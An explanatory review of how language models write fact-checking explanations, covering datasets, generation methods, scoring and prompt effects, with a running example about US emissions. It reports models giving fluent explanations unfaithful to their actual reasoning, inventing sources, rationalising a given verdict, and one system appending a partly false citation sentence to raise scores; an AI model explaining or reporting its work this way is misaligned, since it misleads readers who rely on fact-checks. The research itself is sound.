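# Fact-checking explanations written by language models: how they are made, scored and used, and where they fail

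## What a fact-checking explanation is and what it should do

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. A typical system takes a claim, such as a line from a politician's speech, searches for relevant documents, and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or falls somewhere in between. The attraction is speed, since a professional can take several hours or even days to check one claim by hand (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*).

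A verdict alone gives readers little information, so many fact-checking systems add an explanation, which is a few sentences on why the claim got that verdict. Many papers call this a justification. Language models, which are programs trained to produce text, can write fluent explanations for almost any claim, but whether those explanations deserve belief is a separate question that depends partly on what an explanation is meant to do.

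### From claim to explanation

Fact-checking starts with choosing which claims to check. One common test is whether the public would want to know the truth. In Guo and colleagues' examples, a figure for COVID-19 cases in January passes this test, but "water is wet" does not. Another test is whether evidence could settle the claim, which rules out "cubist art is beautiful".

One claim that passes both is the US congressman Morgan Griffith's statement on 2 November 2020 that "the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prints it as a sample from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that journalists had already checked.

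The next part is the evidence, which AVeriTeC stores as question-and-answer pairs. Griffith's claim has three. The first two give total US greenhouse gas emissions as 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017. The third question is whether the total rose after 2017. The answer is yes, but it relies on a figure for carbon dioxide alone, a preliminary estimate of a 3.4% rise in 2018 after three years of decline. This evidence does not quite match the question, which is often true of real evidence.

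Then the verdict. AVeriTeC allows four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label covers two situations, as Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) explain in *AVERITEC*: sources that disagree, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. Griffith's claim has this label. (Labels such as "supported" are safer than "true", because most systems never assess whether the evidence itself is reliable.)

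That verdict is open to argument. Emissions in 2017 were about 12% below those of 2007. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would have been roughly 6,690 million tons, still well below the 2007 figure. A reasonable person could judge the claim "supported" from the same three answers. Choosing "conflicting" depends on a judgment that the numbers in the evidence can't settle, namely that "succeeded" suggests emissions were still falling and that leaving out the latest rise is therefore misleading.

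Bridging that gap is the explanation's job. Guo and colleagues regard a list of the retrieved evidence as a weak form of justification, because a proper one also has to set out how the evidence bears on the claim, what assumptions come in, and how the reasoning runs. A sample explanation for Griffith's claim, the author's own and not from AVeriTeC or any system, might go:

> The US did reduce its total greenhouse gas emissions, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but an early estimate shows carbon dioxide emissions rising by about 3.4% in 2018. The claim leaves out this rise and makes the reduction look steadier than it was. The verdict is conflicting evidence.

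The third sentence is the only one that a table of figures could not replace. It is also the one readers are most likely to dispute, which is a good reason to write it down.

### Why prose, and not a score or a highlight

Professional fact-checkers published their reasons long before anyone automated the job. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents. All ten stressed linking to the sources, data and tools behind a check so that readers could repeat it. One compared this to showing your working in maths class. A Polish fact-checker wanted readers to be able to trace every step, including the page number in a database. Some avoid paid software because their readers could not run it. Another Polish interviewee, the director of a fact-checking organisation, objected on principle to a tool that labels claims true or false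 without giving reasons, saying "it would be censorship".

The interviews also show that how a verdict should be explained depends on what the verdict is. If a claim is flatly false, the explanation needs to say how the checkers know that. A half-true claim, such as Griffith's, needs more context and a longer argument, because the writer has to grant what is right before explaining what is missing.

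Even the reasons that human fact-checkers publish are a reconstruction of the investigation. Several interviewees struggled to say how they actually reach a verdict, and some spoke of instinct. One described the research as chaotic and the article as an orderly path laid through it afterwards. The explanation stays honest because readers can check its steps.

The simplest thing software can add to a verdict is a confidence score. The fact-checkers who talked to Warren and colleagues were split on its value. Some paid close attention to it, and one from India said that a tool's high confidence made him more confident too. Several others found the numbers unhelpful, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted a reason with the score. He said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical of a tool, but that "70% because the data come from a scientist with several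 retracted papers" would be wonderful.

A different approach highlights the words in the input that mattered most to the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the example of whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These are in the relevant part of the text, but they do not connect "the most populous county" with Los Angeles County, which is the inference the reader needs. Some methods address this by highlighting pairs of phrases. For Griffith's claim, the highlighted words might be "reducing", "6,472.3" and "rose", and the reader would still have to work out why a rise in one year counts against a fall over ten.

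Highlights have a further problem when they come from attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that govern how much each word draws on the others. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, separate interpretability, meaning that an expert can analyse how a model decides, from explainability, meaning that the model produces a rationale. Attention weights may provide interpretability without explainability. They may not even provide interpretability, because researchers have found that some words with high weights could be deleted without changing the prediction, while some words with low weights were crucial to it.

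Proponents of free text base their case on these shortcomings. In *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, Augenstein (2021) argues that the inner workings of deep neural networks are hard to explain, but that people who base decisions on a network need to know how it reached its answer. Augenstein adds that European Union law has begun to require explanations from models used for decision-making. Guo and colleagues argue that journalists have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence, since calling a claim false is often not enough, and that this need grows when the verdict comes from a black box. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), who survey 199 papers in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, note that researchers generally see these systems as support for a human decision. The person deciding needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the verdict,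 and prose can provide them without requiring any training in machine learning. Prose can also include background knowledge, while a highlight is limited to the words of the input.

This argument is a better reason to want explanations than to trust the ones a model writes. When an explanation highlights words in the input, a tester can delete them and see whether the verdict changes. A sentence the model composed can't be tested this way because it was never part of the input. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that a model can generate an explanation that fits the verdict but does not represent how the model reached it.

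### What makes an explanation good

Kotonya and Toni compared ten systems against eight properties. An explanation should be actionable, causal, coherent with what the reader already knows, presented in context, interactive, impartial, brief and chronological. In the running example, an actionable explanation would offer a corrected claim, such as "US greenhouse gas emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007". A chronological one would respect what was known when Griffith spoke, and might point out that he spoke in late 2020 while the evidence stops at 2018. None of the ten systems produced actionable or chronological explanations, and none used a causal model. All ten explained only the final step, from evidence to verdict, and not why the system had picked those documents.

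Warren and colleagues fairly object that the eight properties reflect what developers think makes a good explanation, without input from the people who would use it. The list also mixes qualities of the text (brevity) with qualities of the system (causality) and of the interface (interactivity). Four other qualities matter more for judging what a language model writes, and they are easy to confuse. All the variants below are again the author's own.

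**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. The sample above is fairly plausible. So is this:

> According to the Environmental Protection Agency, US emissions fell every year from 2007 to 2017, then rose 3.4% in 2018 as the economy grew. The claim leaves out the 2018 increase.

The variant reads at least as well as the original, but it lacks **groundedness**, which means that the evidence given supports the explanation's statements. The evidence does not mention the agency or the economy, and it contains no year-by-year figures. The phrase "after three years of decline" even suggests that the fall was not continuous. In the 2023 AVeriTeC paper, Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe a real case of the same failure, in which ChatGPT correctly marked a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens as supported but cited a nonexistent statement by the US Department of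 Agriculture.

How strictly to require groundedness is a judgment call. In AVeriTeC, annotators may write explanations that go beyond the evidence if common sense supports the step. Suppose the claim is that half of a group was vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence is that 33% were vaccinated by 31 January. An annotator may write that such a jump in one day is unlikely. It would be unreasonable to forbid this inference just because it is not in any document.

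**Faithfulness** is how far an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its verdict. The baseline system in the same paper makes a handy illustration, because the way it reaches a verdict is so simple. A classifier labels each question-answer pair as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and a fixed rule turns any mixture of supporting and refuting pairs into "conflicting evidence". If it labelled Griffith's three pairs in the way one might expect, an explanation faithful to that rule would be:

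> Pair 1: irrelevant. Pair 2: supporting. Pair 3: refuting. Both kinds present, so: conflicting evidence.

This explanation accurately records the rule, though few readers would find it convincing and it leaves out why the classifier took the third pair as refuting. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should treat it that way because there may be no explanation that can meet a yes-or-no standard. They also called for researchers to separate faithfulness more clearly from the other things people want from an explanation.

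The original sample, word for word, would also illustrate the reverse case if it came from a model that had learned a shortcut. Suppose that claims in which a politician "succeeded" at something usually had the label "conflicting evidence" in the model's training data, so the model gives that label whenever the pattern appears. It would give the same verdict with all three answers removed. The explanation is still fluent, its figures are correct and come from the evidence, and the verdict matches the annotators', but the emissions figures had no effect on the verdict. Nobody could discover this from the explanation alone, because faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model that produced the verdict. Checking it requires access to the model, or at least the ability to change its input and observe the output.

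That leaves **usefulness**, which is whether an explanation improves a reader's own judgment of the claim. Sun calls it utility and defines it by the user's goal, such as making more accurate decisions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition for readers deciding whether a model's answer is right. A justification is good if it helps them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and bad if it leads them to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

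Zhu and colleagues measure how well readers can judge whether a model's answer is correct when they are given a justification. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the justification. They then take the rate of correct judgments with the justification in each group and average the four rates with equal weight. The equal weighting matters because, if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer without reading the justifications is also right 90% of the time. Under this measure, that reader scores 1 in the two groups of correct answers and 0 in the two groups of incorrect ones, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

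An explanation can have the other three qualities and fail here. Suppose the search finds only the figures for 2007 and 2017, and the system returns "supported":

> US greenhouse gas emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, a drop of about 12%. Verdict: supported.

This explanation is plausible and grounded in what the search returned, and it may well be a faithful account of the verdict. But the verdict is wrong according to AVeriTeC's label, and the explanation makes it easier to accept. Researchers call accepting a wrong verdict over-reliance. Adding the sentence "The search found no figures for any year after 2017" would help a lot, because readers would then know where to look next.

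Guo and colleagues define a good justification as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning, whether or not the verdict is correct, while Zhu and colleagues define it by its effect on the reader, regardless of the model's actual reasoning. Sometimes one text satisfies both definitions. If the model with the shortcut reported that it had reacted to the word "succeeded", the report would be faithful and would give the reader an excellent reason to ignore the verdict. But the unfaithful sample could also be useful, because it gives readers the right figures to judge the claim for themselves.

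Fact-checkers are divided on this too. Some of those Warren and colleagues interviewed would accept an explanation they could easily understand and pass on to readers, even if it didn't match how the tool worked. An American investigative journalist was warier of a tool that describes its own method, asking "is it hallucinating the methodology".

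## How explanations are generated

Whether a tool can accurately describe its method depends partly on what the method is. The first systems, in 2020, shortened articles written by human fact-checkers. Later systems write from raw documents, write a case for each side before a classifier picks the verdict, or produce a whole article with citations. These approaches differ in how much work humans did beforehand and in whether the verdict came before or after the text.

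### Summarising a finished fact-check

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of generated explanations for fact-checking verdicts. It used reports from PolitiFact, an American site that rates political claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Each rating comes with a report that ends in a justification of about four sentences. The researchers removed the justification and trained a model to produce something like it from the rest of the report, which averages 904 words.

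The model's explanation consists of four sentences copied from the report. Nobody had marked the right sentences for it to learn from, so a program created training examples by picking the four sentences in each report that shared the most two-word sequences with PolitiFact's own justification. DistilBERT, a small language model, was trained on these examples to recognise similar sentences. It scores every sentence in a new report, and the top four become the explanation.

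A second model learned to predict the rating from the claim and the report. A third learned both jobs at once. Its two halves share some internal layers, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors:

total error = 0.9 × (error in choosing sentences) + 0.1 × (error in predicting the rating)

The weights look lopsided, but they bring the two errors to roughly the same size. Neither half receives the other's output.

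Joint training raised the macro F1 of the ratings from 0.313 to 0.323 on 1,255 test claims, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and misapplied labels, and counts every label equally. A classifier given PolitiFact's short justification instead of the report reached 0.443. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the report showed overall, which the human writers had already done in the four-sentence justification.

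The joint model's explanations had slightly less word overlap with the human ones, with a ROUGE-1 score of 35.1 compared with 35.7 for the separate model. The program's own selection of four sentences scored 43.6. However, three annotators who ranked the explanations for 40 claims preferred the joint model's to the separate model's on average. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for PolitiFact's justification, 1.90 for the joint model and 2.03 for the separate one. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that joint training improves overall quality, but the evidence is weak. One of the three annotators preferred the separate model, and agreement between annotators was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is a common minimum.

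In another test, two annotators labelled claims true or false from the explanations. Both chose the correct label for 40% of the human justifications, 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the separate model's. This test comes closer to measuring usefulness than word overlap does, but it didn't include a comparison with annotators who saw no explanation.

Explanations made of sentences copied out of context can be unclear or incomplete. One claim was that Representative Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress. The separate model's explanation includes a sentence beginning "That, again, compares to the median", without showing what "that" refers to. It ends with a question about whether Moore really is the most absent, and the model did not select the sentence that answers it.

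In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Truong and Tian (2026) point out the more basic problem that a fact-check article exists only after somebody has verified the claim. For Griffith's claim about emissions, this system would start from an article in which a journalist had already found the figures, noticed the rise in 2018 and decided that it mattered. Picking four good sentences from that article may help a reader in a hurry, but it doesn't show whether software could have done the checking. Atanasova and colleagues themselves named explanations built from web evidence as the obvious next step.

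The choppiness was easier to reduce. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) describes a program that inserts, deletes or moves phrases in the copied sentences at random. After each edit, the program scores the text for fluency, closeness in meaning to the original, brevity and the number of names it contains, and keeps the edit if the score clears a threshold. A paraphrasing model then smooths the result. The method is considered unsupervised because it needs no examples of good rewrites. On the PolitiFact data, it raised the Flesch reading-ease score from 58.8 (fairly difficult) to 66.3 (plain English).

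The editing also changed facts. One explanation dealt with a rumour that armed Muslim men had fired on hikers near Los Angeles. It originally reported no evidence of a crime by the men police had detained. After editing, it reported no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", which turned the supposed victims into the suspects. The program compares meaning using keywords and an overall similarity score, and a swap like this probably changes both very little.

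Generative language models have largely replaced these systems. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023), published during the transition, found that summaries improved when the claim guided them, and improved again when the system extracted sentences before a language model rewrote them. Vykopal and colleagues describe how developers now either prompt generative models directly or train them further for the task. The risk has shifted from clumsy text to fluent text that departs from the evidence.

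### Writing from retrieved evidence

JustiLM (Zeng and Gao, 2024) retrieves documents relevant to the claim and writes its explanation from those, instead of from a finished fact-check article. According to Truong and Tian, the article serves only as an extra signal during training. Once trained, such a system can handle a claim that nobody has checked yet, which the summarisers could not do.

Zeng and Gao also built a benchmark, ExClaim, whose reference explanations are the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks. Each claim comes with the web pages that the fact-checkers used as evidence. The setup therefore still relies on professionals to choose the relevant pages, which may be the hardest part of fact-checking.

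Even evidence picked by a professional is messy. Truong and Tian looked at 200 claims from WatClaimCheck, the collection from which ExClaim derives. Each claim had between 2 and 94 documents, ranging in length from one word to more than 148,000. Some files contained only navigation menus, cookie banners or paywall messages. Another program therefore has to select the text the model is given, and readers of the explanation are usually told nothing about that selection.

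This design fails when the search misses evidence, such as the 2018 figure for Griffith's claim, because the explanation then leaves it out too. For some false claims, the right document may not exist. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, note that human fact-checkers deal with this by going to the claim's source and checking whether it is reliable and whether the claim reports it accurately. A system that retrieves and condenses passages doesn't do this unless someone adds a step for it.

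Comparing JustiLM's output with the closing paragraphs of a human-written article shows how closely it resembles a good explanation, but not whether it reflects how a person or a model reached the verdict.

### Arguing both sides before deciding

Evidence on real claims often conflicts, and a model that has to digest all of it in one go may do badly. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, split the work into three steps:

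1. A generative model sorts the evidence sentences into those that support the claim and those that refute it.
2. The same model writes two short texts, a supporting justification and a refuting one.
3. A classifier, which the researchers train for the purpose, takes the claim and both texts and predicts the verdict.

For Griffith's claim, the supporting text would cite the fall in emissions up to 2017, and the refuting text would cite the rise in 2018. The classifier would then have to choose a label.

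The best classifiers were RoBERTa and XLNet, which are older and much smaller than the models that wrote the justifications. On LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, macro F1 reached 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier system. On RAW-FC, which has three labels, it reached 0.88, compared with 0.61, though the test set has only 200 claims.

Taking the justifications away shows how much the classifier relies on them:

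| Input to the classifier | LIAR-RAW | RAW-FC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and both justifications | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Claim and supporting justification only | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claim and refuting justification only | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Claim only | 0.24 | 0.46 |

This is better evidence than most that generated text contributes to a verdict. However, Kumar and colleagues removed the justifications during training, so the table shows only that the texts are informative in general, not which sentence determined the verdict on a particular claim.

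When the researchers gave both justifications to a generative model and simply prompted it for a verdict, macro F1 on LIAR-RAW was oddly low, between 0.11 and 0.14. Every model did better when prompted with the raw evidence. The results also depend heavily on which model wrote the justifications. RoBERTa scored 0.88 on RAW-FC with texts by Meta's Llama and 0.49 with texts by Google's Gemma. So Llama's justifications contain something that a trained classifier can use but a prompted model can't. It may be the strength of the argument, or it may be the wording, if a model's prose becomes strained or vague when it has to defend the weaker side. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, and the difference matters a great deal for anyone who wants to show these texts to readers as the reasons for a verdict.

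When one side has no evidence, the model writes that side's justification from its own knowledge. On LIAR-RAW claims with no evidence sentences at all, the classifier still scored 0.48, higher than its 0.43 on claims with over 50 pieces of evidence. One possible reason is that these are old PolitiFact claims, and the model may have been trained on PolitiFact's verdicts. Neither justification for such a claim is grounded in supplied evidence, and their style may not show this.

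With this design, readers get a case for the claim, a case against it and a label, but no explanation of why one case outweighed the other, which was the only point in dispute on Griffith's claim.

### Writing the whole article

Professional fact-checkers publish articles that do more than justify a label. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, interviewed four experts from fact-checking organisations about what an article should contain. The experts wanted the claim's origin and context, its likely interpretations, sources that readers can consult, and an argument leading from the evidence to the verdict. One predicted that an AI system would skip the argument and "just give a summary of the evidence".

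The team then built QRAFT, in which three language-model agents imitate a newsroom. A planner extracts key points from each document and drafts an outline. A writer turns the outline into an article, which the planner can send back up to five times. An editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and lists changes to make, again for up to five rounds. QRAFT beat earlier systems, including JustiLM, on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers found its articles considerably worse than those by experts. Struß and colleagues, some of whom also worked on QRAFT, write that the main failing of model-written articles is that they do not build coherent, evidence-based arguments that properly explain the verdict.

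Article writing became a public competition in 2026, as Task 3 of CheckThat!, an annual series of shared fact-checking tasks. Each system receives a claim, the verdict that human fact-checkers gave it, and the documents they consulted, and must return a full article with inline citations. The test set has 1,158 claims. The final score is the mean of four measures:

- Entailment: a classifier compares three-sentence chunks of the generated article with chunks of the expert's article, in both directions, and estimates how far each follows from its best match.
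- Citation recall: the share of cited sentences that their sources support.
- Citation precision: a stricter version, which also penalises unnecessary citations.
- Coverage: the share of the supplied documents that the article cites at least once.

Entailment, then, is about resemblance to a human article, and the citation scores are about groundedness. Nothing here measures faithfulness or usefulness.

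Truong and Tian's entry, which came third, uses an approach they call verdict anchoring. Their program discards documents that look empty or irrelevant and selects the most relevant sentences from the rest. It gives those sentences and the human verdict to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, so the model writes towards a known conclusion. A last step repairs badly formatted citations. In a trial on 200 claims, the prompt with the verdict raised citation precision from 0.05 to 0.21 and recall from 0.14 to 0.30, compared with what they describe only as a plain prompt. Entailment rose only slightly, from 0.298 to 0.311. Truong and Tian suggest that a model which needn't work out a conclusion has more capacity left for citing properly. That is plausible, but the two prompts may also have differed in other ways.

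Their entry also shows how a scoring rule can affect an explanation. After the model finishes, the program appends a sentence listing the discarded documents as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Truong and Tian openly say they added it to raise the citation scores. A reader would take the sentence as a frank admission of limits. But the program discards any document whose opening has too little in common with the claim, so some of the listed documents may have been readable, which would make the sentence partly false.

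*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the second-place system, which uses a fixed template instead of model-written prose. The template has an opening sentence, one sentence copied from each document and introduced with "According to" and the site's name, and a conclusion. The system's only language model checks whether a copied sentence is likely to pass the citation test. When larger models wrote the article instead, the score fell by 0.026 with one model and 0.070 with a bigger one, in trials on 29 and 50 claims.

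*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a process closer to a newsroom's, with separate steps for planning, writing, self-criticism and checking citations. The team finished eighth.

| System | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (winning team) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| Galat and Rizoiu | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
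| Truong and Tian | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Organisers' baseline (one prompt) | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The length of Hasan and colleagues' articles may explain their low entailment score better than a missing line of argument does. Hasan and colleagues told their model to write 250 to 450 words, while the experts' articles average 2,105, so most of what an expert wrote had no counterpart in the generated article. They take the score as a sign that their articles cite well sentence by sentence but don't reproduce the expert's line of argument. They may be right, but the template has no line of argument, and its entailment score was the second highest of the eleven teams.

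For Griffith's claim, the template would produce a list of three cited figures and a verdict. Guo and colleagues consider such a bare list of evidence a weak justification. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their findings concern the scoring, not the quality of the writing. Coming second with this template is some evidence that explanations are hard to score automatically, but it reveals little about how to explain a verdict.

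### Which comes first, the verdict or the explanation

All these designs produce the verdict first, the explanation first, or both at once. Camburu and colleagues compared these orders in 2018 on a related task, deciding whether one sentence entails another. Atanasova and colleagues report that, in that comparison, writing the explanation first produced better explanations but less accurate labels. The order also limits what a reader can infer about the verdict.

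If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. In CheckThat! Task 3, for example, the verdict came from a human who never saw the explanation. At most, the reader learns that someone can make a case for the verdict from this evidence. A fluent model can write a decent case for almost anything, so a good explanation is little evidence that the verdict is right. One expert interviewed by Sahnan and colleagues complained that language models invent arguments and web addresses to fit the verdict they have. Some prompts explicitly ask for an explanation that fits the verdict. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), the prompt gave models a claim, its label and the evidence, and required a "label-consistent conclusion".

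By contrast, Hasan and colleagues instruct their planner to record any conflict between the evidence and the given verdict, and their writer to explain the conflict rather than argue it away. This safeguard is sensible and would be easy to test by giving the system wrong verdicts and counting how often it flags a conflict, but they report only the competition scores.

When a system produces the verdict and the explanation together, as the joint model of 2020 did, both come from shared internal layers. They may well draw on the same parts of the report, but this isn't guaranteed, and the four sentences could support "false" while the classifier predicts "half true". One advantage is that the sentences come from the input, so the deletion test for highlighted words also works on them.

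Current language models don't really have this third option. They write one word after another, so when prompted for both a verdict and an explanation, they produce one first, often whichever the prompt lists first. If a model reasons at length before answering, even a verdict at the top of the visible answer may follow pages of hidden text.

When the explanation comes before the verdict, it can affect the verdict. Kumar and colleagues' classifier uses this order, as does chain of thought, where a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Researchers can test for an effect directly by changing the explanation, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes too. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the explanation mattered, since the model might have reached the same verdict anyway.

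Writing the explanation first doesn't make the reasoning good, either. In Task 2 of CheckThat! 2026, which deals with claims about numbers and dates, each claim comes with 20 reasoning traces written by a language model. Competitors train a program to rank the traces and take the verdict from the top one. Whether a trace counts as relevant depends only on whether it ends in the correct verdict, although Struß and colleagues describe the task as a way to assess the quality of the reasoning as well. A trace that misread the 2018 emissions figure as a fall but still reached the correct verdict, "conflicting evidence", would count as relevant.

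## When the explanation follows the prompt instead of the evidence

A fact-checking prompt usually contains more than a claim and some evidence. It may include demonstrations (worked examples using other claims), state the verdict and ask only for the reasons, or tell the model to argue for one side. Kumar and colleagues use prompts of this last kind for each side. Any of these additions can shape the explanation, which may still read as though it came from the evidence.

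Developers put example explanations in a prompt partly so that the model will copy their length, tone and layout. This imitation is a fault only when the model also copies a step of the argument. Including a verdict in the prompt is riskier because it settles the conclusion in advance. An instruction to argue for one side does this openly. A model that follows such an instruction, as ChatGPT does when someone asks it to argue for a false claim, is working as intended, but there is a danger that readers may see the explanation without the instruction.

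### A template on the wrong claim

An invented case shows how a demonstration can mislead. Suppose a prompt contains one worked example, Griffith's claim about emissions. Its explanation ends: "The claim leaves out this rise and makes the reduction look steadier than it was. The verdict is conflicting evidence." The new claim is that a town's library opened in 1998. The evidence is a page from the council's website, which gives 1998 as the opening year and mentions a renovation in 2011. The model writes:

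> The library did open in 1998, but the council renovated it in 2011. The claim leaves out this renovation and makes the building look older than it is. The verdict is conflicting evidence.

The explanation states the facts correctly but reaches the wrong verdict. Griffith's missing year mattered because "succeeded" suggested that emissions were still falling, but a renovation has no bearing on when a library opened. The explanation's second sentence is worded as a reason but doesn't support the verdict. A groundedness check might well pass the text, since both dates are in the evidence.

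A tester can't tell from one bad explanation where the mistake came from, because the model might have produced the objection about the missing renovation without any demonstration. The tester can check by keeping the claim and evidence fixed and replacing the demonstration with one in which the evidence plainly supports the claim. If the objection disappears, it probably came from Griffith's example. But a better demonstration could also help a model that was reasoning properly, so the tester should include, as a control, some claims that really do leave out something important. A model working from the evidence would produce an objection for those claims but not for the library claim, whichever demonstration it was given.

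Another test changes only the label in the Griffith example, to "supported". If the model's verdict on the library claim changes too, the model is taking its labels from the demonstration. The tester can also add a line to the prompt stating that the library claim is false. A model that follows the prompt will find a reason to agree, perhaps that the renovation created the present building.

All these tests need many claims and repeated runs, because a model's output can change for no obvious reason. They help identify what produced the explanation. Removing the evidence is a separate test that shows whether the verdict depended on it.

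Some researchers try to limit the influence of the examples in a prompt. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, used one example for each verdict and drew new ones at random each time. They also put each example in square brackets so that smaller models wouldn't confuse it with the case at hand. Drawing new examples stops one odd example from affecting every result, but it doesn't measure how much the examples matter.

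### What models take from demonstrations

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the label test on a large scale, though on bare labels without explanations. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. A prompt normally held 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In several set-ups, demonstrations with nothing but wrong labels kept over 90% of the benefit of correct ones. (GPT-J was an exception on classification tasks, where its performance fell by nearly 10%.)

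Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. The models apparently learned what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out, but made little use of which answer went with which input.

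On this evidence, changing Griffith's label might not change the library verdict at all, which is mildly reassuring. But a model that picks up the layout of its examples and is barely affected by whether they are correct might do the same with an argument. That is an extrapolation, since Min and colleagues did not test explanations and their models are now old.

### GPT-3 explains itself

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether adding explanations to the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt improved the answers, and whether the explanations the models then generated were reliable. They used OPT from Meta and GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI. The work is old now, but few later studies separate the ways an explanation can fail as clearly.

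There were three tasks, with 250 test examples each:

- Puzzles: a short passage says who spends time with whom and what their jobs are. Asked who hangs out with a student, the model should answer "Mary", because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. The prompt held 16 demonstrations.
- Two-paragraph questions: the answer requires facts from two paragraphs, and two misleading paragraphs sit beside them. The researchers chose the questions so that InstructGPT would get about half right. The prompt held six demonstrations.
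- Sentence pairs: the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt held 32 demonstrations.

None of these is fact-checking, although the sentence pairs come close to comparing a claim with evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no explanations in the prompt, with the explanation before the answer, and with the answer before the explanation.

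| Model (none / explanation first / answer first) | Puzzles | Two-paragraph questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

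Explanations gave the three weaker models small gains at best and sometimes made them worse. InstructGPT lost 15 points on the sentence pairs when it had to explain before answering. Only text-davinci-002 improved on every task when it explained first. Ye and Durrett declined to say why, because OpenAI had not published how that model differed from InstructGPT.

They then judged the explanations in two ways. An explanation was "factual" if it was grounded in the passage. It was "consistent" if a person reading it would conclude that the model's answer followed. A program could check both on the puzzles, with these results in per cent:

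| Model | Grounded, explanation first | Consistent, explanation first | Grounded, answer first | Consistent, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2 | 47.2 | 64.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

Ye and Durrett conclude that models tend to produce explanations that are consistent with their answers but less likely to be factual. On the puzzles, the order of answer and explanation matters more than this summary suggests. All four models wrote explanations that fitted the answer better and the passage worse when the answer came first. In that order, InstructGPT's explanations fitted its answer 95% of the time and the passage only 52% of the time, as one might expect when an explanation is generated to support an answer already given. When the explanation came first, three of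 the four models wrote explanations that fitted the passage more often than the answer.

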